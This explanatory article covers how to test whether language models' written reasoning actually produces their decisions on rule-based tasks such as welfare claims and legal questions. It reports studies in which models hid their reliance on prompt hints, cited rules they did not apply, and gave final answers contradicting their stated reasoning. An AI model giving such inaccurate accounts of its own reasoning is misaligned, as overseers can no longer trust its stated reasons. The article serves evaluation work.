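The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. People saw pictures instead of numbers, and might also have found numerical shortcuts if they had seen digits. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, close to the figures for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much narrower than 7% against 27%.

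When the models received pictures, accuracy alone would instead have understated o3's grasp of the rules. o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often identified the right rule but failed to apply it.

Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable approximations of how the models solved the puzzles. A matching rule is better evidence than one that merely sounds right, but a model could also find the grid in another way and then describe a rule that fits it. The study covered only models from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

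### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of how information gets from the prompt to the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the information that determines the answer passes through it; otherwise, some of that information goes directly from the prompt to the answer. Faithful reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete (it contains everything in the prompt that influenced the answer), and necessary (changing it changes the answer). In RGDT-Bench, completeness concerns what the rules require rather than what influenced the model.

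One common test adds a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer, acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

Another test removes a step from the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the answer changed in 28% to 35% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B when the text contained conflicting cues, such as a review that praised a film's story but not its acting. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. Low figures are hard to interpret because some answers have more than one sufficient reason. If a welfare claim fails on both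 age and capital, removing the step about age should not change the refusal.

A third approach compares a model's reasoning when it gives opposite answers to the same question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the reasoning steps usually remained very similar and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed along with its answer.

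Other evidence is more encouraging. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though that work tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A chain of thought is therefore probably more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a decision the model could make without one.

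Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested models' legal reasons in *Cited but Not Consulted* by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the legal authority the model had to apply. For example, they asked whether a set of facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. Across seven open-weight models and four datasets, the models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of responses. On the Article 8 and Article 3 questions, the six smaller models changed their verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases.

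An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The clearest results come from contract questions where the two correct answers differed. A model that applied the right clause every time would have changed its verdict in all of these cases, but six models did so in only 50% to 67%. Each model had only 12 such cases, and a model may also have kept its verdict because it misread a clause it was trying to apply. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a correct citation as proof that the model based its verdict on the cited rule.

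Asking a model to review its own reasoning is not a reliable solution. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that, among ten models, those whose later checks agreed more with their earlier outputs also tended to repeat more medical mistakes that physicians had identified.

### Changing one fact and checking the reason

A dedicated test set, which isolates one condition at a time, also works for a language model. The tester can check the stated reason along with the decision. Take the valid claim of the 84-year-old woman, written out as an application letter, and change her age to 30:

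| Decision at 30 | Stated reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | She is under 60 | The model applied the age condition in this case |
| Refuse | Her capital is too high | The decision is right, but the reason is false |
| Grant | All six conditions hold | The model misjudged the age condition |
| Grant | She is under 60, but the final answer is "grant" | The decision does not follow from the reasoning |

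A model's final answer can contradict its stated reasoning. In RGDT-Bench, one model concluded that a buyer could not reclaim VAT on a computer for private use, then gave the opposite as its final answer.

Some edits should change the model's reasons but not its decision. Suppose a 34-year-old man is too young to qualify and also has too much capital. If the tester changes his age to 70, the model should still refuse the claim but stop listing age as a failed condition. If it still lists age, its stated reasons don't reflect the facts, and a test that scored only decisions would miss this error.

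The tester can also keep the facts the same and change the rule. If the prompt sets the pension age at 70 for everyone, a woman of 65 should no longer qualify. A model that still grants her claim may be using a pension age from its training data instead of the one in the prompt.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) offers a way to organise such tests. It pairs each legal case with edited versions, some of which should change the outcome and some of which should not, and records which part of the reasoning each edit targets. The edits that should leave the outcome unchanged include rewording and changes to legally irrelevant facts. They matter because models can be unstable. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question, the verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases. A tester should therefore run each version several times and compare the effect of changing the age with the effect of rewording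 the letter.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) asks models whether changing one piece of evidence, with everything else fixed, could change the decision that the rule requires. A tester could ask a model this question and then make the change. For example, if the model answers that age could change the decision but grants the claim at every age, it can state the condition without applying it.

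Facts are harder to edit in real texts because they may be implied in several places. A woman's age, for example, may also be implied by her date of birth or a remark about her retirement, and an edit that misses either clue creates a contradictory case. When a language model assigns factors to court cases and expert rules derive the verdict from those factors, the tester can edit a sentence about an interpreter, for instance, and check that only the relevant factor changes.

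Systems that retrieve past decisions need a further test. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave seven models written policies and similar past cases. Four of the models shifted their decisions toward the recorded outcomes of close variants of the request. The requests were close calls, where an earlier decision might reasonably carry some weight, but DeepSeek also carried over wrong outcomes from the case store. Two instructions failed to remove the influence of past outcomes on DeepSeek. A tester can detect this influence by reversing the recorded outcome of a past case, leaving the rules and the new applicant's facts unchanged, and checking whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention the past case.
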